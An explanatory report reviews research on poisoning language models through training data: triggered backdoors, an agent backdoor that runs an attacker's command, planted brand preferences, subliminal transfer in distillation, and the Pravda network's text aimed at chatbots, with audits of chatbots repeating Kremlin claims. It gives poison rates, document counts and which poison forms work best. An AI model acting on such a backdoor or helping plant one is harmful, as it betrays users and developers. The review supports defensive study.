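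Making a model worse at everything is harder than planting a backdoor, because all the clean text in the training corpus counteracts the poison. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates to study this general decline than researchers use to plant backdoors.

Preference bias lies between these two cases. It competes with what the corpus already contains about its subject, which may be almost nothing or millions of pages.

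Anthropic describes Souly and colleagues' finding about 250 documents as a result about simple, low-stakes backdoors, and leaves open whether it holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The study didn't test opinions, though people often quote the figure as if 250 web pages could change a chatbot's. Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting a page into the corpus at all, rather than producing enough documents, because somebody who could guarantee that one page would enter could simply make it longer.

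### From backdoors to preferences

Graf and colleagues tested poisoning aimed at a model's opinions. Their results show how hard it is to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. They planted short questions and answers favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, at three poison rates, and used the name-swapping test to measure how far each model had moved towards the favoured company.

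The table shows the shift in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size. The numbers in brackets are approximate counts of poisoned tokens, calculated from the size of each corpus. All figures are for base models, before the tuning that weakens such shifts.

| Model size (parameters) | Poison rate 0.001% | Poison rate 0.01% | Poison rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 (26,000) | +9.5 (260,000) | +18.6 (2.6 million) |
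| 150 million | +4.7 (60,000) | +16.0 (600,000) | +20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | +6.5 (104,000) | +15.1 (1.0 million) | +19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | +11.1 (284,000) | +17.6 (2.8 million) | +20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 (520,000) | +18.7 (5.2 million) | +19.0 (52 million) |

Within each row, more poison generally meant a larger shift. But the corpus stays the same size within a row, so the poison's share and its amount rise together, and the trend doesn't separate their effects.

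The columns are more informative. A larger corpus from the same source should contain proportionally more ordinary text about Boeing, so at a fixed poison rate, poison should make up about the same share of the text about Boeing. If only that share mattered, every model in a column would shift by the same amount. The shifts are nearly equal in the 0.1% column, but in the 0.001% column the shift almost quadruples from the smallest model to the largest.

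Matching cells by the number of poisoned tokens gives a different result. The 65-million model shifted by 9.5 points with 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709-million model by 11.1 points with 284,000, although its poison rate was ten times lower. This fits the idea that the count matters for preferences too. The results fit less well at roughly half a million poisoned tokens, where the 150-million model shifted by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion model by 11.2. Larger models may also learn more from the same text, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the count. Small differences also mean little with only 20 test statements for each pair of companies.

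The number of texts an attacker must plant depends on whether their count or their share of the training data determines the effect. Assuming about 50 tokens per planted text, it took roughly 5,700 to shift the 709-million-parameter model by 11 points. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 5,700 comments might be enough again if the count matters, but it would take 200,000 if the share matters. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need about 4 million attempts in the first case and about 150 million in the second.

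The right-hand column shows another limit, as the shift hardly changed between 2.6 million and 52 million poisoned tokens. For each pair of companies, Graf and colleagues drew all the poison from 40 questions and answers, so the largest model must have been trained on each of them many thousands of times. Further copies probably had little further effect on how it responded to the test statements, which gave other reasons for preferring the company. A campaign with more varied arguments might cause a larger shift, but the researchers didn't test one.

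In a second study from 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues also found that the amount of poison matters once the planted behaviour is harder than producing gibberish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, then tuned each one on clean data into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

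At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. When the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in unrelated material, the figure was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison, using the rare string and a single training run at each rate. Success fell from 20.0% at the full rate to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. That was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues had used, yet the backdoor barely worked. The clean tuning may explain some of the difference, since the main experiments of Souly and colleagues did not include it.

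Model size also had a strong effect. Success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three were trained on the same number of poisoned documents in a corpus of the same size, so neither the count nor the share of poisoned documents can explain the difference.

The study also bears on planted beliefs, because the poison's effect depended heavily on its form. Some documents showed the behaviour in sample conversations, and others described it in ordinary prose as a fact about how systems work. In the largest model, the descriptions produced the 92.7% and the sample conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns the description as a fact and can later act on it in situations the poison never showed. If they are right, text that asserts something may affect a model more than text that demonstrates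 the desired answer, at least for behaviour of this kind. In Graf and colleagues' base models, by contrast, removing the labels that made the poison look like a conversation changed the shift by only a few points.

Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the leading companies' models, which are far larger than theirs, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes. The largest model in any of these corpus-poisoning experiments is still the 13-billion-parameter one from 2025, and the poisoning taught it only to produce gibberish.

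### False medical claims

Vaccines are a hard subject to poison because a large corpus already contains a lot of accurate text about them. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues investigated how much misinformation it would take to make a model's medical answers more harmful. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used open training corpus, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the senior researcher works.

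In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation written by a language model. The 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

This result differs from the 250-document finding, though the two are sometimes treated as the same. Alber and colleagues planted false claims that needed no rare trigger and had to compete with accurate text, so their result is closer to preference bias. They also used eight times as many documents and got a much smaller effect. Their result shows that a small share of poisoned text can matter even on a well-covered subject, but not that count matters more than share, because 2,000 articles and 0.001% are the same poison measured in two ways.

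Standard tests did not detect the change. The technology site TechSpot reported that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used. Such a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so a model can get nearly all of them right while repeating a false claim that none of them covers.

Alber and colleagues therefore built a program that checks the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the established relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The program picks out the medical phrases in an answer and looks for matching relations in the graph. If it finds no support for a phrase, it flags the answer. The program reads only the finished text, so it works with any model, and it can run on an ordinary computer.

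The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), a review of medical uses of language models, its precision was about 80%, so about one alarm in five was false. A hospital could probably accept that if a clinician reviewed the flagged answers. But the method can only check claims against facts that somebody has already established and entered in the graph. It could flag a claim that falsely blames a vaccine for a disease, but not the claim that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus, because the graph would have no fact to check it against.

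## What later training removes and what it leaves

Most people use a language model only after post-training, the tuning that turns it into an assistant. Someone who plants text on web pages has no part in this stage, so a planted preference affects the public only if it survives the tuning.

### Poisoned corpus, clean tuning

Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2024. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens that included poison. They then tuned each model on clean data in two steps. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, is ordinary training on good answers to users' questions. The second, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the other.

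The researchers tested four aims separately, each at a poison rate of 0.1%. Three were backdoors. In the first, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, and the model still did so on up to 100% of test prompts after both tuning steps. In the second, a trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which in a real product might include a company's private instructions. This backdoor also survived tuning. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of that text than clean models given a hand-written request designed to extract it.

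The third backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but tuning stopped this from working. A safety classifier did not consistently rate the poisoned models as less safe than clean ones. However, the trigger often made the answers incoherent.

The fourth aim was a preference bias that needed no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of facts, and wrote conversations in which the assistant always favoured the same side of each pair. After tuning, the poisoned models' answers favoured that side more often than clean models' answers did, on questions that had not appeared in the poison. One tuned 7-billion-parameter model generated an answer that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with false areas for both.

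Only the gibberish attack was tested at lower poison rates. It survived tuning at 0.001%, but this does not show that a preference would survive at that rate.

The safety tuning may explain why one attack failed and the others didn't. It contained many harmful requests with safe answers, which contradicted the third backdoor, but probably little about printers and nothing about the gibberish trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

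According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024, in *Sleeper Agents*, that backdoors could survive safety training, and that training against them sometimes made a model better at recognising its trigger. They had planted those backdoors by tuning models that were already trained. In later experiments with poisoned corpora, the command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived, but Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor did not.

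Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after every training stage. In the largest model, with the file path as the trigger, it succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for completing tasks. The success rate was low before tuning because the base model had not learned the agent's conversation format. The backdoor began to work once clean tuning taught the model that format. A low success rate at one stage is therefore weak evidence that the poison has had no effect.

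### How much of a brand preference remains

Graf and colleagues studied in more detail how tuning affects planted brand preferences. Their poisoned base models favoured Citroën, Boeing or Pfizer over a rival. They applied supervised fine-tuning to these models, using clean examples of general conversation and safe answers, and then repeated the name-swapping test. The table shows the average shift towards the favoured company at the highest poison rate, 0.1%, in percentage points compared with a clean model.

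| Model size (parameters) | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Tuning removed much more of the shift in the two largest models than in the others. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift that remained no longer depended on the amount of poison. It was 2.3 points at a poison rate of 0.001%, 3.3 points at 0.01% and 2.6 points at 0.1%.

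A shift of 2.6 points is close to the limit of what this test can measure, because it amounts to one or two statements out of 60 (20 for each of three pairs of companies). The shift may still be real, since all 15 tuned models, covering five sizes and three poison rates, leaned towards the poisoner's company. But this is weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because models of the same size are compared with the same clean model and all of them are tested on the same statements.

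The result also depended on how the poison was written. The figures above come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could filter out fairly easily. Graf and colleagues also tried the same claims without the user and assistant labels. This was the most realistic poison in the study, closer to what somebody might post under a news article. It shifted the two largest base models by 17.4 and 18.2 points, but after tuning the shifts were +0.1 and −0.3, too small for the test to detect.

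Commercial models are far larger and may still be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoor better, and suspect this is because they are better at retaining a rare association through tuning. A brand preference may behave differently from a backdoor, because ordinary tuning examples often show balanced answers to questions about which of two things is better but never contain the backdoor's trigger. None of these studies tested that explanation.

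### What the likelihood test can show

The name-swapping test only compares the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers, so the model writes nothing. This makes the test sensitive to leanings that might rarely appear in a sample of written answers, and no judge is needed to decide whether an answer is biased.

However, a model may hardly ever write even the more probable of two sentences. Suppose a tuned chatbot gives a sentence praising Boeing's safety a probability of one in a million, and the same sentence about Airbus one in 1.2 million. The test counts this as a win for Boeing. A user who asked about safety would almost certainly see neither, because the chatbot would nearly always write something like "Both companies have strong safety records."

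The test can also miss a large change. If poisoning raised the Boeing sentence from a tenth as likely as the Airbus sentence to nine tenths as likely, the Airbus sentence would still be more likely, so the score would stay the same. The test doesn't measure omissions either, such as an answer that mentions complaints about only one of two kettle makers.

A tuned model's remaining shift of 2.6 points does not mean that 2.6% more of its answers would recommend Boeing. The effect on real answers could be zero, or larger when a user insists on a one-word choice. Measuring it would require comparing written answers from poisoned and clean models.

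### Whether tuning deletes a preference or hides it

Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison, but tested the tuned models in a chat format. Part of the fall from 19.0 points to 2.6 after tuning may come from this change of format rather than from any loss of the preference. Testing the tuned models in the original format would help to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of format.

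Research on biases that nobody planted suggests that tuning often changes when a bias appears without removing its source. For example, models tend to abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced this tendency in multiple-choice tests largely to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one piece of text to another. These heads already played the same role in base models, most of which followed hints in plain text. Tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, was enough to activate the heads in chat format too.

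*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that post-training left stereotypes in the same places inside three families of open models and changed their strength only modestly. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers tuned models on different sets of instructions and found that the models' cognitive biases, which resemble systematic errors in human judgement, still depended mainly on the original training.

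Some of the tools used for tuning can also carry biases. Many developers train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers so that it can learn to write better ones, and they usually build the reward model from a base model. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built from the Gemma and Llama families inherited different values from their base models, and further training reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. If a developer built both the chatbot and its reward model from one poisoned base model, the reward model might fail to penalise the planted preference, or might even reward it.

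All these biases come from patterns that run through a whole corpus, while the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted came from 40 short texts per pair, repeated many times. Tuning may erase such shallow preferences more completely. But examples of polite conversation contain little that would make a model unlearn a claim about Boeing, and they do teach it to avoid taking sides. Tuning therefore seems more likely to hide a planted preference than to delete it, though no experiment has settled this. The difference matters to developers because further tuning or an unusual prompt could bring a hidden preference back, and some methods are designed to expose one.

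### How a preference can spread through unrelated data

Post-training can also add a preference. Developers often use distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it, and called this subliminal learning. The lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German, described earlier, are a related case.

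*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers give a teacher model a standing instruction that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then tune a student model on these lists, starting from a copy of the same original model without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

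Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with politicians in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), training each student on 10,000 lists of numbers. A student of the open model Qwen2.5-7B whose teacher was instructed to favour Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, named him in about 0.06%.

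Inspecting the numbers would have revealed little. In a test with pandas, a simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing the panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists, where 0.50 is guessing. But the effect was erratic. Another model, Ministral-8B, acquired almost no preferences, and some Qwen students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's preference passed to the student through the numbers only when both started from the same model. Their explanation, as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), is that learning to copy such a teacher on any subject tends to move the student in the direction the teacher has already moved.

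A simplified calculation shows why. Let d be the list of changes that the preference made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be a list of how strongly each parameter affects some unrelated output. If the changes are small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by J·d, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by ηJ(J·d), where η is the learning rate. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

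d · ηJ(J·d) = η(J·d)²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher's direction. For example, with two parameters, d = (3, 1) and J = (1, −2), the difference in output is 3 − 2 = 1, and the student moves in proportion to (1, −2). Its second parameter moves opposite to the teacher's, but the overlap is still positive. If the student had started from a different model, the difference in output would include many things unrelated to the preference, so the overlap would no longer be a square and the step could point toward or away from the teacher's direction.

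In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to the student's predictions, using networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student is shown images of random noise and is trained only to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that have nothing to do with digits, yet it classifies digits much better than chance.

This calculation assumes that the preference changed the teacher's parameters, but in the owl experiment only an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Tuning the student on the lists the teacher wrote gave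 it a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference passed on. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why the preference passes so poorly between them.

A preference can still pass between models that don't share a starting model, though sharing one helps a great deal. Tang and colleagues tested many small models with number lists and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the two models differed in both starting parameters and training data order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. *Phantom Transfer* reports passing preferences between different models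 through ordinary written answers, although Feng and colleagues note that people and models can often find subtle traces of the preference in that text.

Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen in normal development. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they tuned the whole model, and it usually weakened or vanished when the standing instruction used in testing differed from the one used in training.

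Feng and colleagues reject the idea that LoRA itself is the cause. With about 25,800 lists, a fully tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA adapter. But full tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more lists. They also found that asking a student directly can miss the preference. Many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in answers to everyday requests.

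Another experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closest to a poisoned corpus. They gave teacher models a preference by training them on documents that present one animal, such as the bear, as people's favorite. Each student model then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the researchers trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Companies commonly use such probabilities to train smaller models. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students that shared a starting model with their teacher had no consistent advantage.

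Students acquired much less of the teacher's preference when the statements about bears were at the beginning of each document instead of the end, even though the teacher's own preference was about as strong. A developer who measures a teacher's bias therefore doesn't know how much of it a student will inherit.

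## Campaigns that aim text at chatbots

The experiments described so far used models that the researchers had trained or tuned themselves. The best-documented attempt to publish text on the open web for machines to read is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. Several organisations have tested how often chatbots repeat Kremlin-aligned claims, and their headline figures range from 5% to about 70%.

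Most of these tests used chatbots that can search the web, so they mainly measure retrieval. A link to a Pravda article doesn't show that the model trained on it. When a chatbot repeats a false claim without a link, an outsider can't tell whether the claim came from training, came from a page the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite, or had no source. Evidence about training has to come from web archives and from models that run without search.

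### The Pravda network

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites. The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is separate from the older Pravda.ru website.

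All the articles on the sites are copied from elsewhere. Software takes them from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram, translates them, and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or subjects. One site is about NATO and another is about the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is extrapolated from two days of publishing. For *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites each published in 48 hours, in January and early February 2025. They found an average of 213.4 articles per site and scaled it up to the whole network and a full year. NewsGuard then gave the result as the total for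 2024.

More than half of the articles in the sample came from one Serbian-language site. Without that site, the same calculation gives about 2 million articles a year. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the Project thinks its estimate is too low. The order of magnitude is probably right.

Hardly anyone reads these articles. NewsGuard cites traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one English-language site and 1,006 for the NATO site, compared with 14.4 million for RT's site. The network's Telegram channels have 43 followers on average. The sites also have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling.

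The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch between output and readership that the network may exist to feed language models, a tactic it called LLM grooming. The inference is reasonable but indirect. The Project also considered that the operators may simply want to saturate the web, or may hope that people will find a claim more believable after seeing it on several sites. A contractor paid by the article might produce much the same mismatch.

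Other propagandists have said openly that they want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. One planning document reported 200,000 web pages for a project aimed at Germany and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Another proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, with Russia-friendly passages added to the most-read pages. Baker and Bengani found three such Armenian sites, which the sites' hosting company suspended in June 2026.

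These files are good evidence of what the campaigns intended but poor evidence that they worked. The German target may not have had a precise meaning, but it probably referred to getting pages into chatbots' search results, since an outsider can't train a commercial model on a monthly schedule. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) also warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

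### Two audits of the same claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first large test of the network's influence in March 2025. Alyukov and colleagues, who work at universities in Britain and Switzerland, ran another test on 22 April 2025 that reused five claims from NewsGuard's test.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
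| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in a neutral, a leading and a malicious way | 13 yes-or-no questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims from Pravda stories |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a warning to be cautious | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

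The last row shows that the two tests' results differ less than the headlines suggested. Pravda pages turned up about as often in both, but the chatbots endorsed false claims much more often in one than in the other.

The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of that gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained the ban, although Ukraine's president had never banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and required the answer to start with yes or no. A chatbot has to examine the claim to answer that question, but it can answer the "why" question by accepting the premise.

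A third of NewsGuard's prompts were also written to produce misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. If all of those prompts had succeeded and all the others had failed, the overall figure would still have been 33%. The Truth Social answers show that this isn't what happened, but the overall figure doesn't separate the three styles of prompt.

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme, and that it did not separate claims the chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. The second objection is only partly fair, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that refuted a claim counted as a debunk. However, an answer that repeated a claim and advised caution did count as misinformation.

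Their own scale errs in the other direction, by undercounting. They counted ten answers as not supporting disinformation even though these listed Pravda sites among "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story equal standing with the truth. Reclassifying them would raise the 5% to about 7%, so the scoring seems to matter less than the questions.

The effective sample is also smaller than 416, because the answers come from 52 combinations of a chatbot and a question, each tried eight times, and most chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time. All 34 answers that linked to the network came from five of those combinations. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of these answers and xAI's Grok-2 the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to a Pravda site. A change in how Copilot chose its search results could have removed most of the effect.

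NewsGuard's design can show that chatbots often repeat false claims when asked leading or hostile questions, while the academic test shows that they usually answer plain questions about the same sort of claim correctly. Neither shows how often ordinary users see Pravda's claims, because neither team started from real users' questions.

### Data voids

The idea of a data void comes from research on search engines. Alyukov and colleagues use it to explain the Pravda links. They argue that a chatbot's search turns up unreliable pages when there are few reliable ones.

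Their results fit this well. The three questions on famous claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no links to the network. The five obscure questions produced 20. One was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, a detail that mainstream newspapers had no reason to cover. The remaining 14 links came from NewsGuard's questions, which were also quite specific.

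NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which similarly found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

Alyukov and colleagues go further and treat data voids as an alternative explanation to grooming. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. This argument is less convincing because added pages have the most effect where little else has been written. A flood of text should therefore succeed on obscure subjects first, and perhaps only there, so partly successful grooming would produce the same pattern they found.

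They consider the possibility that the network aims at data voids, but reject it because the sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not the Western press has covered it. This is a fair argument about intent, but a network that copies everything will still fill some voids, and the user gets the same answer whether or not the network intended to fill them.

Going by the percentages in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. Gemini never linked to the Pravda network, so most of the false confirmations in the study have no visible connection with Pravda. Gemini's false confirmations may have come from other websites, from training or from invention. Alyukov and colleagues think pure invention unlikely, because several chatbots confirmed the same claims, but they didn't test for it.

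### Newer audits

The choice of questions also explains much of the variation in the results of the 2026 audits. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, deliberately looked for data voids. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

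In this audit, an answer counted as repeating a claim even if it included a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. That is about 34% and 20% of all 128 answers. These figures are better to compare with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, and they are still much higher, as one would expect from questions chosen for their lack of reliable coverage.

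One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude reported the Russian Defence Ministry's statement and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral got the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from an unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence for the claim, so testing a question once is a poor guide to what the next user will see.

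In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 recent false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran, asking about each narrative once in a neutral question and once in a question with a false premise. The chatbots debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's March 2025 test. Some of the difference may be real improvement, but the newer test had no malicious prompts and used different claims.

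NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which the earlier audits had not done. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Search results failed to challenge false narratives more often than chatbots did, and the two linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. The automatic summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the narratives for which they appeared.

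Demos, a British think tank, tested how chatbots handle claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers put 50 claims from the group's articles to five models in English, French and German. The models endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without disclosing what kind of source was behind it, and in 52% they rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

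OpenAI replied that its model in the study, GPT-4.1 Mini, was retired and available only to developers. The five models tested also included Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages may not describe the chatbots most people were using by then.

Sources also disagree about what the study shows about intent. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes the group's pages as systematically configured for machines and notes that 98% of those audited let AI crawlers take all their text. But websites allow this by default, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of a plan. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but rejects the conclusion that Russia set up the sites for chatbots.

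GDI tested Claude with a blocklist of 191 known propaganda sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to prove that blocking is useless, but *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible reason for the result. Trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives because many of them were on mainstream sites.

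### What has reached the training data

In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, the most direct evidence so far about training. Its researchers searched the web archive Common Crawl for the network's articles. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and, a year later, roughly 40,000 from the English-language site alone.

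That is a steep rise, but the number is still small compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release of Common Crawl. If Pravda pages reached the final Olmo 3 mix at the same rate as the average web document in its pipeline, about one in eighty, only 500 would remain. The rate could be lower because the pages are copies of articles published elsewhere, or higher because machine translation gives old articles new wording.

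DFRLab predicts that this material will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects important to Russian foreign policy, and it cites the 250-document result, which did not involve opinions. A few hundred articles about the war in Ukraine would be a tiny share of the English text on it. They could matter more for a claim that nobody else has written about, or in a language with little available text.

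DFRLab tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had learned. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. They did this with material from three sources.

The clearest result involved an article that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published in January 2023, alleging that the United States ran biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word.

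Llama reproduced none of the text the researchers tried from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023. DFRLab correctly concludes that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in a model's training data, but the test doesn't show that Meta left the site out. Models mostly memorise passages they have trained on many times, so Llama could have trained on each of those pages once and still failed to reproduce them.

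The third source was Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that circulate state media under other names. Its sites load their articles with code that runs in the visitor's browser, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked lacked the article text. But the same sites also carried paid press releases in plain text. Llama reproduced some companies' phone numbers and, almost word for word, a release announcing a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War. Whether propaganda reached the model seems to have depended partly on how a web page loaded its text.

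None of this tests the Pravda network itself, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles after that. DFRLab had no access to a comparably large base model with a later cutoff, so the effect of Pravda's text on models trained since then remains unmeasured.

The RT test supplied RT's own opening sentence, so it tested whether a model could recite the article. A model can do that without being influenced by the article, just as it can complete a famous speech without leaning towards the speaker's politics.

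Pro-Kremlin text, whatever its origin, gets into the web datasets that developers use. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages, built mostly from large public collections of web text. The developers removed sites that EU countries had banned for spreading propaganda, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

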